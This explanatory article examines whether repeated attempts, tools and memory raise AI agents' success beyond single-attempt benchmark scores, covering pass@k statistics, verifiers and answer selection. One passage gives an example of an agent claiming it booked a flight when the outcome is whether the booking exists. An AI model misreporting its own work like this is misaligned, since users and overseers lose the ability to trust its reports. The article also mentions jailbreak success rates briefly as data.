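# Do persistence, tools and memory make AI agents more capable than single-attempt scores suggest?

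## What is a single attempt, and what does an agent add to it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, so it can open files, run programs or search the web, read the results and choose its next step. Researchers usually measure both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic tests, and they most often quote the share of tasks a system solves in one attempt. People are rarely limited to one attempt. A programmer whose first fix fails reads the error message and writes a second. An agent can do the same, but researchers disagree about how much difference this makes. A system that scores 40% on the first attempt may be much more capable with time, tools and notes, or it may keep failing the same tasks at greater expense.

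### One call to a model

The basic unit is the model call, a single exchange in which software sends the model text and the model returns text. The software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and the software turns them back into text. The simplest example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a manual for programmers who call the company's Claude models, sends the greeting "Hello, Claude" and uses 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens.

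The manual's next example adds a question to the same conversation. The request is now 30 tokens long because it also contains the first greeting and reply. The model keeps nothing between calls. Training fixed its weights (the numbers that hold what it learned), and a call does not change them. What looks like memory in a chat is earlier text supplied again with the new request. Anthropic has begun to offer temporary storage of conversations on its servers, so the programmer doesn't have to resend them, but the model still has to take in the earlier text as input.

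The context window is the maximum number of tokens in one call, input and output together. The instructions, the conversation so far, the tool descriptions, each tool's results and the reply all count toward it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's newer models take up to a million tokens and most older ones take 200,000. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens to about 500 pages. A bigger window only partly helps, because accuracy and recall get worse as it fills, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot".

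A model can do a lot of work in a single call. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning counts as output. In one example in Anthropic's manual, a single-letter answer uses 32 output tokens. A request can allow up to 128,000 output tokens, so a model can draft a fix, find faults in it and draft another before it begins its visible answer. But it cannot run any of those drafts to see whether they work.

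### The agent loop

The harness, the software around the model, carries out the actions the model requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. That is normally when a benchmark attempt is submitted and a verifier (anything that judges correctness, such as a set of tests) grades the result.

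The verifier usually grades the state of the files or the database, which may not match the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists.

Each call in the loop includes the whole history so far, so the total input grows much faster than the history itself. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model's input across all calls totals about 2.5 million. After 100 steps the total is about 10 million. Providers reuse the computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, which lowers the bill but frees no room in the context window. When the window runs short, many harnesses use compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the work so far and the summary replaces the earlier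 history. The run can then continue, but without any information the summary left out.

An agent's score reflects both the model and the harness it runs in, and the harness can matter a great deal. *Pairing Matters* (2026) compares lightweight coding agents on 100 tasks. One model resolved 57 tasks in the mini-SWE-agent harness and 22 in SWE-agent. Neither harness was better for every model, though. A second model resolved 49 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 51 in SWE-agent, and a third resolved 22 and 31.

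### One bug, five set-ups

Django, a widely used Python toolkit for building websites, had a bug in a method that should return an empty result. The method failed to do so when a programmer had combined two database queries. Fixing this bug is one of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that human annotators screened. In the version described on the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group, the agent gets the code and the bug report but no internet access, and a repair counts as working if it passes the project's own tests. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark as flawed and has estimated that 5–10% of its tasks contain errors, so it serves better here as an illustration than as a measure of what the most advanced systems can do.

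With a single reply and no tools, the model gets the bug report, perhaps with some of the code pasted in, and writes a patch. If the fault lies in a file that wasn't included, the model has to guess at the file's contents from what it learned in training. It also can't go back to correct a typing error in the patch.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) records one run on this same bug by a model with tools, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The agent had a helper agent explore the code. It then read further files itself, applied a patch, and checked it with the project's tests and some it wrote itself. The repair passed, though the agent wasted effort. It wrote four nearly identical test scripts, and it ran one test eight times in the same wrong way, getting the same error each time without having changed the patch.

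Tools let the agent read the actual code and see how its patch behaves. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) isolates this difference well in a related task, writing tests that expose faulty programs. It compares DeepSeek V4 Pro used as a single call with the same model used as an agent. Both can submit a program that generates tests, but only the agent can try a candidate against a trusted reference solution, see the result and revise before it submits.

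A third arrangement lets the agent submit more than once within the same run. For the Django bug, it would submit a patch, learn that the official tests had failed, and go back to the code with everything it had already read still in its context window. This corrects an error that the agent's own checks cannot catch, which is believing that the work is finished when it isn't. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, allowed up to 999 submissions in a run. In one condition the agent learned whether each submission was correct; in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer repair tasks, resubmission raised the share of runs with a correct answer by 16.0 percentage points when the agent learned whether its submissions were correct and by 12.7 when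 it did not. For the second figure, a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent could not have said which.

Several independent runs work differently because nothing passes between them. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up agent training, states the usual rule that each attempt restarts both the environment and the agent's history, and that a later attempt gets no solution or feedback from an earlier one. One run on the Django bug might stay in the wrong file throughout, while another opens the right one at the start. Independent runs add variety, but each has to discover everything again, and someone must then work out which of four different patches to keep.

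Finally, a run can start with notes from earlier ones. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for general readers, explains that the model writes a note in one conversation and the software inserts it at the start of a later one. This changes the model's input but not the model itself. For the Django bug, one line on how to run the project's tests might have prevented the agent's eight failures. Hu and colleagues found that not knowing a project's particular test set-up was a main cause of such repeated failures. They also had models derive rules from earlier runs and put those rules in the instructions for new tasks, which cut the cost by at most 22%. Rules that people wrote after studying the same runs cut it by up to 42%. Notes can also be wrong, and how much the various kinds of memory help is a separate question.

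### One reply or one run

The recorded Django run counts as a success at the first attempt, even though eight of its test executions failed. Much of the argument about single-attempt scores goes wrong by confusing one answer with one whole run. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "one-shot" for chatbots that answer once, and contrasts these with agents that act, observe and adjust. On a leaderboard for agents, a single attempt commonly means one whole run that ends in one submission. That run can include dozens or hundreds of model calls. In the 1,200 runs that Hu and colleagues analysed, the average length ranged from about 30 to 78 steps, depending on the model and harness. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user.

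The claim that one-shot scores miss the benefits of trial and error is therefore true of a single reply but only partly true of a single run. A run already includes every error the agent noticed and repaired by itself. It excludes correction from outside, fresh starts, and experience from other runs.

Published scores do not always make clear which of these they include, and even a careful report can leave the meaning of "attempt" unclear. For example, *Glasseek* (2026) tests a small search agent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. One attempt can last up to 500 turns, with compaction along the way. If the agent runs out of turns without answering, it can start over up to four times, and its first answer is final. It scored 54.5% on the first attempt and 61.6% with restarts. In both cases it submitted at most one answer per question and was not told whether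 an answer was right, but the second score allows up to five runs per question.

Other sources give less detail. Of the 61 published sources of benchmark results that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 28 did not state how many submissions a run allowed and 42 gave no limit on tokens. The public SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard was among the clearer ones, with 50 to 250 turns and a single submission. The main SWE-bench leaderboard lists simple agent loops alongside systems that make several runs and review them before submitting, although a separate track uses the same minimal harness for every model. Sources also measure the length of a run differently. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts a thought, an action and its result as three steps, whereas *Pairing Matters* counts model calls.

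For agents, the wider sense of "single attempt" is the useful one: one run that ends in one submission, with no word from outside on whether it is correct. One answer from one model call is a single reply. Three measures build on attempts in this sense:

- pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, on average.
- pass@k, or coverage, is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which.
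- pass^k is the share of tasks for which all k attempts are correct.

The gaps between these measures can be large. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 250 defensive security tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@1 of 67.1% and a pass@4 of 79.2%. *Bank-World* (2026) gave agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model fully completed 19 of the tasks at least once, but none on all eight attempts. One success in eight may be enough for a developer who can check results and discard the bad ones, but a bank that lets the agent act unsupervised on customers' accounts would care about whether it succeeds every time.

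### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that persistence makes agents more capable may mean any of three things.

The boldest claim about persistence, tools and memory is that they bring new tasks within an agent's reach. It is also the easiest to overstate. Two agents could each solve 50 tasks out of 100 in a single run, one by solving the same 50 every time and the other by having an even chance at every task. After four runs, the second agent will have solved nearly all the tasks at least once, but all of them were within its reach from the start. To support the claim, an experiment has to show success on tasks where shorter or less well-equipped attempts almost always fail. McFadyen and colleagues guard against luck by counting a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solve it. Constant failure also needs checking, because Anthropic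 warns that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task itself is most often broken.

Another claim is that persistence makes an agent more dependable on tasks it can already do some of the time. This is a more modest improvement, but many users would find it more valuable. An agent that notices a failed test and repairs its patch turns a likely failure into a success within the same attempt, which raises both pass@1 and pass^k. Extra independent runs raise pass@k without making any single run more dependable, and they help a user only if a person or an automated check can pick out the right answer.

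The third claim is that all this gets real work done for an acceptable amount of money and human effort. Success rates alone cannot establish that. In the Django run, three wasteful habits, including the repeated test, accounted for 17% of the cost, but the benchmark recorded only a pass. Across all their runs, Hu and colleagues put the average share at between 7% and 23%, depending on the model and harness. McFadyen and colleagues measure efficiency as the number of output tokens a model needs for a task it can complete, but this leaves out the time people spend describing the job, waiting for it and checking the result. The project's maintainers may also reject a patch that passes the tests.

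## How much does trying again raise the chance of success?

Suppose an agent has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt. If every attempt starts afresh and p stays the same, the chance of failing twice is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p. At p = 0.2, the chance of at least one success is 36% after two attempts, 67% after five and 89% after ten. In general, about 1/p attempts give a 63% chance and about 3/p give a 95% chance, so a task with p = 0.01 needs about 100 attempts for a 63% chance and 300 for a 95% chance. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

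### Why the single-attempt score is not enough

Each task in a benchmark has its own chance p of success per attempt, and the benchmark's pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k across tasks. Models with the same average p can therefore have different pass@k scores. For example, models A and B could both score 20% on a single attempt. If A has a 20% chance at every task, it reaches 89% in ten attempts, but if B always solves the same fifth of the tasks, it stays at 20%. A second run would tell them apart, because B would solve the same tasks again while A would mostly solve different ones.

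Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given average single-attempt score, coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once in repeated attempts) is highest when every task has the same chance of success per attempt. Any spread in difficulty lowers coverage, because making one task easier and another harder by the same amount adds more failures on the harder task than it removes on the easier one.

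Retries can help much less than they would if every task were equally hard. On the 250 security repairs in *CWE-bench*, GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 64.2%. With the same chance of success on every task, it would have reached 98% in four attempts, but it reached 72.8%. It passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, failed all four on 68, and had mixed results on only 44. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which costs about a hundredth as much per attempt, started lower at 57.6% but had mixed results on 92 tasks and ended slightly ahead at 73.6%. Some of the tasks that failed every time may have little to do with skill, since an attempt also counts as failed if the provider's safety filter refuses the request. Training may also reduce the gain from retries. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that improvements in pass@1 often coincide with declines in pass@k.

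Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate coverage from a limited number of attempts. The obvious method is to make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and put c/n into the formula as p. On average this gives too low an answer, because random error in c/n has the same effect as a spread in difficulty. The standard estimator, which Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2021 with the HumanEval programming benchmark, avoids the problem by counting groups of attempts:

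pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that all failed. With two successes in ten attempts, for example, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimated pass@5 is 78%. The estimate for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the method works only for k up to n. It also gives an estimate of zero for any task without a success, even though 32 straight failures are compatible with a p as high as 9%.

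### Ten thousand attempts

In the founding experiment on current-style language models, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models the same problem up to 10,000 times with the same prompt and settings. The attempts differed only because models pick each token with some randomness. Two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, worked on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F) and competitive programming (CodeContests). Each of these attempts was a single reply without tools. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports that need changes to only one file, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made up to 250 attempts per bug, each a whole agent run.

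Brown and colleagues found that models solved more problems with more attempts in almost every case. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek agent went from 15.9% in one attempt to 56% with repeated attempts. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%. The exception was Pythia, a family of eight older models. None of them solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

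Some of the successes could be luck. The two sets of maths word problems are graded only on the final answer, so in 10,000 attempts a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K solutions by the 8-billion-parameter Llama and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. They did not do this for Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%, and guessing probably explains part of that gain. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had faulty tests that could pass a patch on one run and fail it on another, but the results were similar without those problems.

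### Where the power law comes from

Most of the curves had a similar shape. If c is coverage and k the number of attempts, they roughly followed

log(c) ≈ a·k^b

with a and b fitted separately for each model and task. Both are negative for a curve that rises toward 100%. Each doubling of k then shrinks −log(c) by a fixed proportion, about 19% if b is −0.3. Once coverage is high, −log(c) is nearly the same as the share of tasks still unsolved, so the formula describes slow and fairly steady progress. The fit was approximate, and for one Llama model on MiniF2F it was poor.

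This slow average improvement is odd, because on a single task each doubling of attempts squares the chance of failure, so a failure rate of 50% becomes 25%, then 6%, then 0.4%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this rapid fall on each of 128 MATH problems and traced the slow average to the very hard tasks. After k attempts, a model has solved nearly all the tasks whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and almost none whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k, which shrinks slowly if many tasks have a tiny p.

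If a benchmark's tasks have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. If every task had p = 0.5 instead, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after nine. The unsolved share of the evenly spread benchmark follows a power law, even though each task's own chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially.

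Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, −log(c) falls in proportion to k^(−b), with b now positive, exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). When more of the tasks are very hard, b is smaller and the success rate rises more slowly. This also explains an exception to the power law in data on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. Attackers eventually succeeded with every prompt against Llama 3 8B, so no near-impossible cases slowed the average, and the success rate rose faster than any power law would predict.

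### Predicting many attempts from a few

If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, a modest number of attempts should be enough to predict the result of many more. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) used 1,000 attempts per problem to forecast coverage at 10,000. The mean error was 3.84% over all tasks and 2.53% without MiniF2F.

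Forecasting from a few dozen attempts is harder. The usual method fits a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues show that this breaks the assumptions of ordinary regression, because the points all come from the same attempts and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also start to follow a power law only after more attempts. Some of the fitted lines predicted coverage above 100%.

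They instead fit a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) for p directly to the number of successes on each task, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over it. They also make more attempts at the tasks with the fewest successes, because easy tasks provide almost no information about what happens at high k. On mathematics, programming and jailbreak data, with an average of 1 to 100 attempts per task, this approach predicted coverage at up to 1,000 attempts better than the older methods did.

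The method assumes that every p is above zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. It therefore cannot show whether a benchmark contains tasks the model will never solve, which is often what people most want to know. It also assumes that no information carries over between attempts, so it does not apply to an agent that revises its work after learning that a submission failed.

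### Recent agents

The 2024 models are weak by current standards, and most of their attempts were single replies. Agents from 2025 and 2026 show a similar pattern over fewer attempts. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) ran three models 32 times on each of 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 100 tasks in an easier set, TBLite. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, rose from 21.6% with one attempt to 56.2% with 32. Tmax-9B, a model built on Qwen3.5-9B, reached 61.8% with 32 attempts, close to the 62.3% that the much stronger GLM-5.2 scored with one. But GLM-5.2 also gains from retries, and it stayed ahead of Tmax-9B on TBLite, where its lead was 17.7 percentage points with one attempt and 8.0 with 32.

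Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports on 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated to guess. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, falling from 5.4 points between one run and two to 1.5 points between 16 and 32. GPT-6 Astra is also fairly consistent outside mathematics and security. On the game tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software work, it solved 18 tasks at least once in three attempts and ten of those every time.

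The last column of the table shows 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p set to each system's average score. This assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for a given system.

| System | Tasks | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass@k with equal p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% | about 86% | Brown and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | SWE-bench Lite | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | over 99% | Brown and colleagues |
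| GPT-5 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 32 | 29% | 46% | over 99% | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32 | 21.6% | 56.2% | over 99% | Suvarna and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 32 | 72.8% | 92.0% | over 99% | Suvarna and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | CWE-bench | 4 | 57.6% | 73.6% | 97% | *CWE-bench* |
| GPT-6 Astra | CWE-bench | 4 | 64.2% | 72.8% | 98% | *CWE-bench* |

Retries helped every system, and helped the small or unreliable ones most. None came close to the success rate expected if every task were equally hard, because each of these benchmarks contains tasks that the system almost never solves.

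### Tasks that stay out of reach

A modest change in the task can reduce the chance of success on a single attempt from low to zero. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes tests of a small model, R1-1.5B, on arithmetic in base 7. The model solved 8% of three-digit addition problems on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. It solved no multiplication problems with seven or more digits, however often it tried.

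Repeated failure can't prove that a model's chance of solving a problem is exactly zero. Epoch AI picked ten FrontierMath problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each of them another 100 times, again without success. But if a problem took ten steps and the model had an even chance of getting each one right, a run would succeed about once in 1,000 times, and it would take about 709 runs to have an even chance of at least one success. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach, though the difference between that and an impossible problem may not matter much to anyone paying for the runs.

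Some of the failures may have been due to errors in the benchmark. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in as many as 10% of the problems, but in June 2026 it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in the tiers that GPT-5 had attempted. Scores rose across the board, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the corrected tiers. The plateau at 46% was therefore specific to GPT-5 and a flawed set of problems, and using a stronger model on corrected problems raised the score much more than 31 extra attempts had.

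### Shared mistakes

Fresh attempts can also fail because they keep making the same mistake, and the evidence suggests this can happen even when the attempts are independent. Bay and Yearick analysed records of a small Llama model that answered 500 MATH problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. Its success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, as one would expect if each attempt were an independent draw. Yet the 256 answers to a typical problem were about as varied as 13 equally common answers would be.

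Both findings can be true because p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, already reflects any mistake the model often makes. Suppose a model misreads a problem in 95% of its attempts and solves it in half of the rest. Then p is 0.025, and ten attempts give only a 22% chance of success because most of them repeat the misreading. Trying again doesn't make the misreading less likely, though a different prompt, tool or model might.

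How much a different model helps depends on the tasks. In *CWE-bench*, the three leading agents each solved between 193 and 198 of the 250 tasks at least once, and together they solved 226. The combined figure counts twelve attempts per task rather than four, so variety between models can't explain the whole increase. But GPT-6 Astra solved 17 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 that GPT-6 Astra never did. There was less variety on FrontierMath. Epoch AI divided its runs into six groups, mostly by model, and of the 165 problems that any run had solved, 140 had been solved in at least two groups. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, was the only one to solve 14 of the remaining 25.

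Independent attempts can find most of a solution and still fail, as one detailed case shows. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* examines eleven runs on a problem that the mathematician had contributed to Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The model could execute code and used roughly 100,000 or more reasoning tokens per run, and no run had access to another's work. One run produced the right answer.

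The official solution has seven steps. Together, the ten failed runs found four of them in full and the other three in part, but no failed run scored above 4.5 points out of seven, and their average was 2.2. (Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, so the partial scores are best treated as approximate.) A single run has to get every step right to succeed. If a run had a 70% chance of getting each step right, it would complete all seven only 8% of the time, while ten runs would almost certainly find every step between them. The steps in this problem were far from equally hard, though, and only the successful run fully found the last one, a symmetry that simplifies the final calculation.

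The runs that failed often made the same mistakes. Three extrapolated from small cases and overshot the true value by 6.4% to 6.8%. Two others answered zero because of the same conceptual confusion. Averaging the three estimates would not have removed their error, and a vote would have favoured zero over any of them.

One success in eleven runs suggests a success rate of about 9% per run, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 41%. Another eleven runs could easily have produced no correct answer. The correct answer was also presented as "our best guess", so a user without the answer key would still have had to work out which run was right.

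Newer models have made retries much less important on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that in 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the same tier.

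## Can an agent tell which of its attempts is right?

Extra attempts raise coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but a user usually needs one answer. The chance of submitting a correct answer is coverage multiplied by the chance that a verifier picks a correct attempt when one exists.

### Exact checks

Proof checkers come closest to a perfect verifier. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows. It may reject a valid proof, for instance by running out of time, but Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this matters little, because the model can keep trying until a valid proof is accepted. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) used such checks for 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. An AI system solved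 some of them, and no mathematician had to sort the valid proofs from the invalid ones.

Software tests are less exact. They cover only the cases someone thought to include, so a faulty program can pass. A correct program can also fail. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the benchmark itself lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems, some of those solutions failed.

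### What a small error rate does

Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct and the verifier accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 590 accepted answers, or 16%, are correct, because wrong attempts outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1.

In general, if p is the share of attempts that are correct, t the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, then

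share of accepted answers that are correct = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Ten times as many attempts would give 950 correct answers among 5,900 accepted ones, which is still 16%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what this means for a system that makes N attempts and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. With a = tp for the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s for the chance that it is accepted at all,

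chance of success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The chance of success therefore levels off at a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the example, the chance of success is about 1% with one attempt, 7% with ten and 16% with 100, and it stays there with more attempts, while coverage keeps rising toward 100%.

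Accepting wrong answers does far more damage here than rejecting correct ones. If the verifier accepted every correct attempt, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it instead accepted 0.1% of wrong attempts rather than 5%, that share would rise to 91%. Task difficulty matters just as much. On a task where half the attempts are correct, the original verifier would be right about 95% of the answers it accepts. Selection is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where people most want many attempts.

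If two such verifiers made independent errors, requiring them to agree would raise the share from 16% to 78%. But language models that judge answers tend to accept the same wrong ones. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority verdict from more judges can even make things worse, because it amplifies whatever most of them believe. On MATH-500, it increased the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones, though this did not happen on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

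*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project in which an agent called Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 of its answers. Of the 200 that mathematicians could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. The filter was still useful, since the team could not have read 700 answers. A formal proof checker would have caught the 137 flawed answers, but not the 50 that correctly answered the wrong question.

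### Votes and scores level off

If there is no test to run, the simplest method is a majority vote, which submits the most common answer. Brown and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B's answers to 128 MATH problems. They also tried submitting the answer rated highest by a reward model, which is trained to score answers, and a vote weighted by those scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer (coverage) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the share answered correctly by the method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

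The accuracy of voting levels off as attempts are added because rare correct answers don't change which answer is most common. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. Voting also needs answers that can match. It works for numbers, but two good patches for the same bug will rarely be identical.

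A scorer can in principle pick out a single correct answer among thousands. Iyengar shows that as the number of attempts grows, the scorer's chance of choosing a correct answer approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. If a few wrong answers score as well as the best correct ones, more attempts will produce more of both.

### Weak models and imperfect tests

Brown and colleagues showed that a cheap model with many attempts could beat a single attempt by an expensive one. Stroebl and colleagues argue that this often fails when the tests used to choose among the attempts are imperfect. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and 50 for each task in the similar MBPP. They accepted the programs that passed the benchmarks' original tests, then used much larger test sets to check which of those were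 correct.

The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong, which limits how much retries can help. If only 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, it can never match a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, even with unlimited computation. Several models in the experiment could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

Part of the reason is that weak models write more wrong programs, so more of them pass the tests. But on these benchmarks and on CodeContests, Iyengar found that a wrong program was more likely to pass if a stronger model wrote it.

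Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm done by wrong programs that pass the tests. When they set that harm at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. Programs that pass only on later attempts come mostly from hard tasks, where a larger share of the passing programs is wrong. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, it was best to make no attempts.

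The argument is sound, but the limit depends on the tests as well as the model, and better tests would raise it. The experiment also used short exercises and older models, so its figures are weak evidence about current agents.

### Where better selection comes from

One reply to this pessimism is to combine many poor verifiers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combine 33 reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver. Weaver estimates how accurate each verifier is and weights it accordingly, because some verifiers are much better than others and simply averaging their scores works badly. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, since it can infer most of what it needs from how often pairs of verifiers agree. Two verifiers that make independent errors will agree very often only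 if both are accurate.

Llama 3.3 70B gave 100 answers to each question in four mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. On average, its first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and majority voting raised this to 72.2%. Weaver, which combines the verdicts of 33 verifiers, reached 87.7%, close to the 91.9% of questions for which at least one of the 100 answers was right. Running all 33 verifiers takes a lot of computation, but a small scorer trained on Weaver's verdicts kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. Correct answers were common in these benchmarks, which made them easier to pick out. Weaver had trouble finding them on AIMO 2024, a harder mathematics set where few of the answers were correct. Adding verifiers also brought diminishing returns, because they shared biases on hard questions.

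Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, explain more generally when selection can work by separating coverage from identifiability, which is whether the available evidence distinguishes a correct attempt from a wrong one. They prove that high coverage does not guarantee identifiability. For example, if a model picks at random among 100 options, one of which is wrong, nearly every attempt is correct, but no number of attempts will reveal the wrong option without some other clue.

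Even weak evidence can help an agent tell which attempt is right, and a local check, which tests a single step or candidate, can supply it. Suppose a check never rejects a good candidate but rejects only one bad candidate in five. Given one of each, it identifies the good one 20% of the time and the agent has to guess otherwise, so the choice is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 101 independent comparisons of this quality would be right about 98% of the time. This works only if the comparisons are independent and each is more likely than not to favour the good candidate. Repeating an identical test 101 times adds no information, and if a judge tends to prefer the wrong candidate, asking it more times makes the wrong choice more likely.

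Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested whether models could pick a correct patch from several attempts on SWE-bench Verified. They ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, eight times on each bug. Model-based critics filtered the patches, and a model compared those that were left in pairs without seeing the official tests. A single run solved 67.0% of the tasks, at least one of the eight runs solved 79.0%, and the selected patch solved 76.4%. Most of the remaining failures were tasks on which none of the eight patches was correct.

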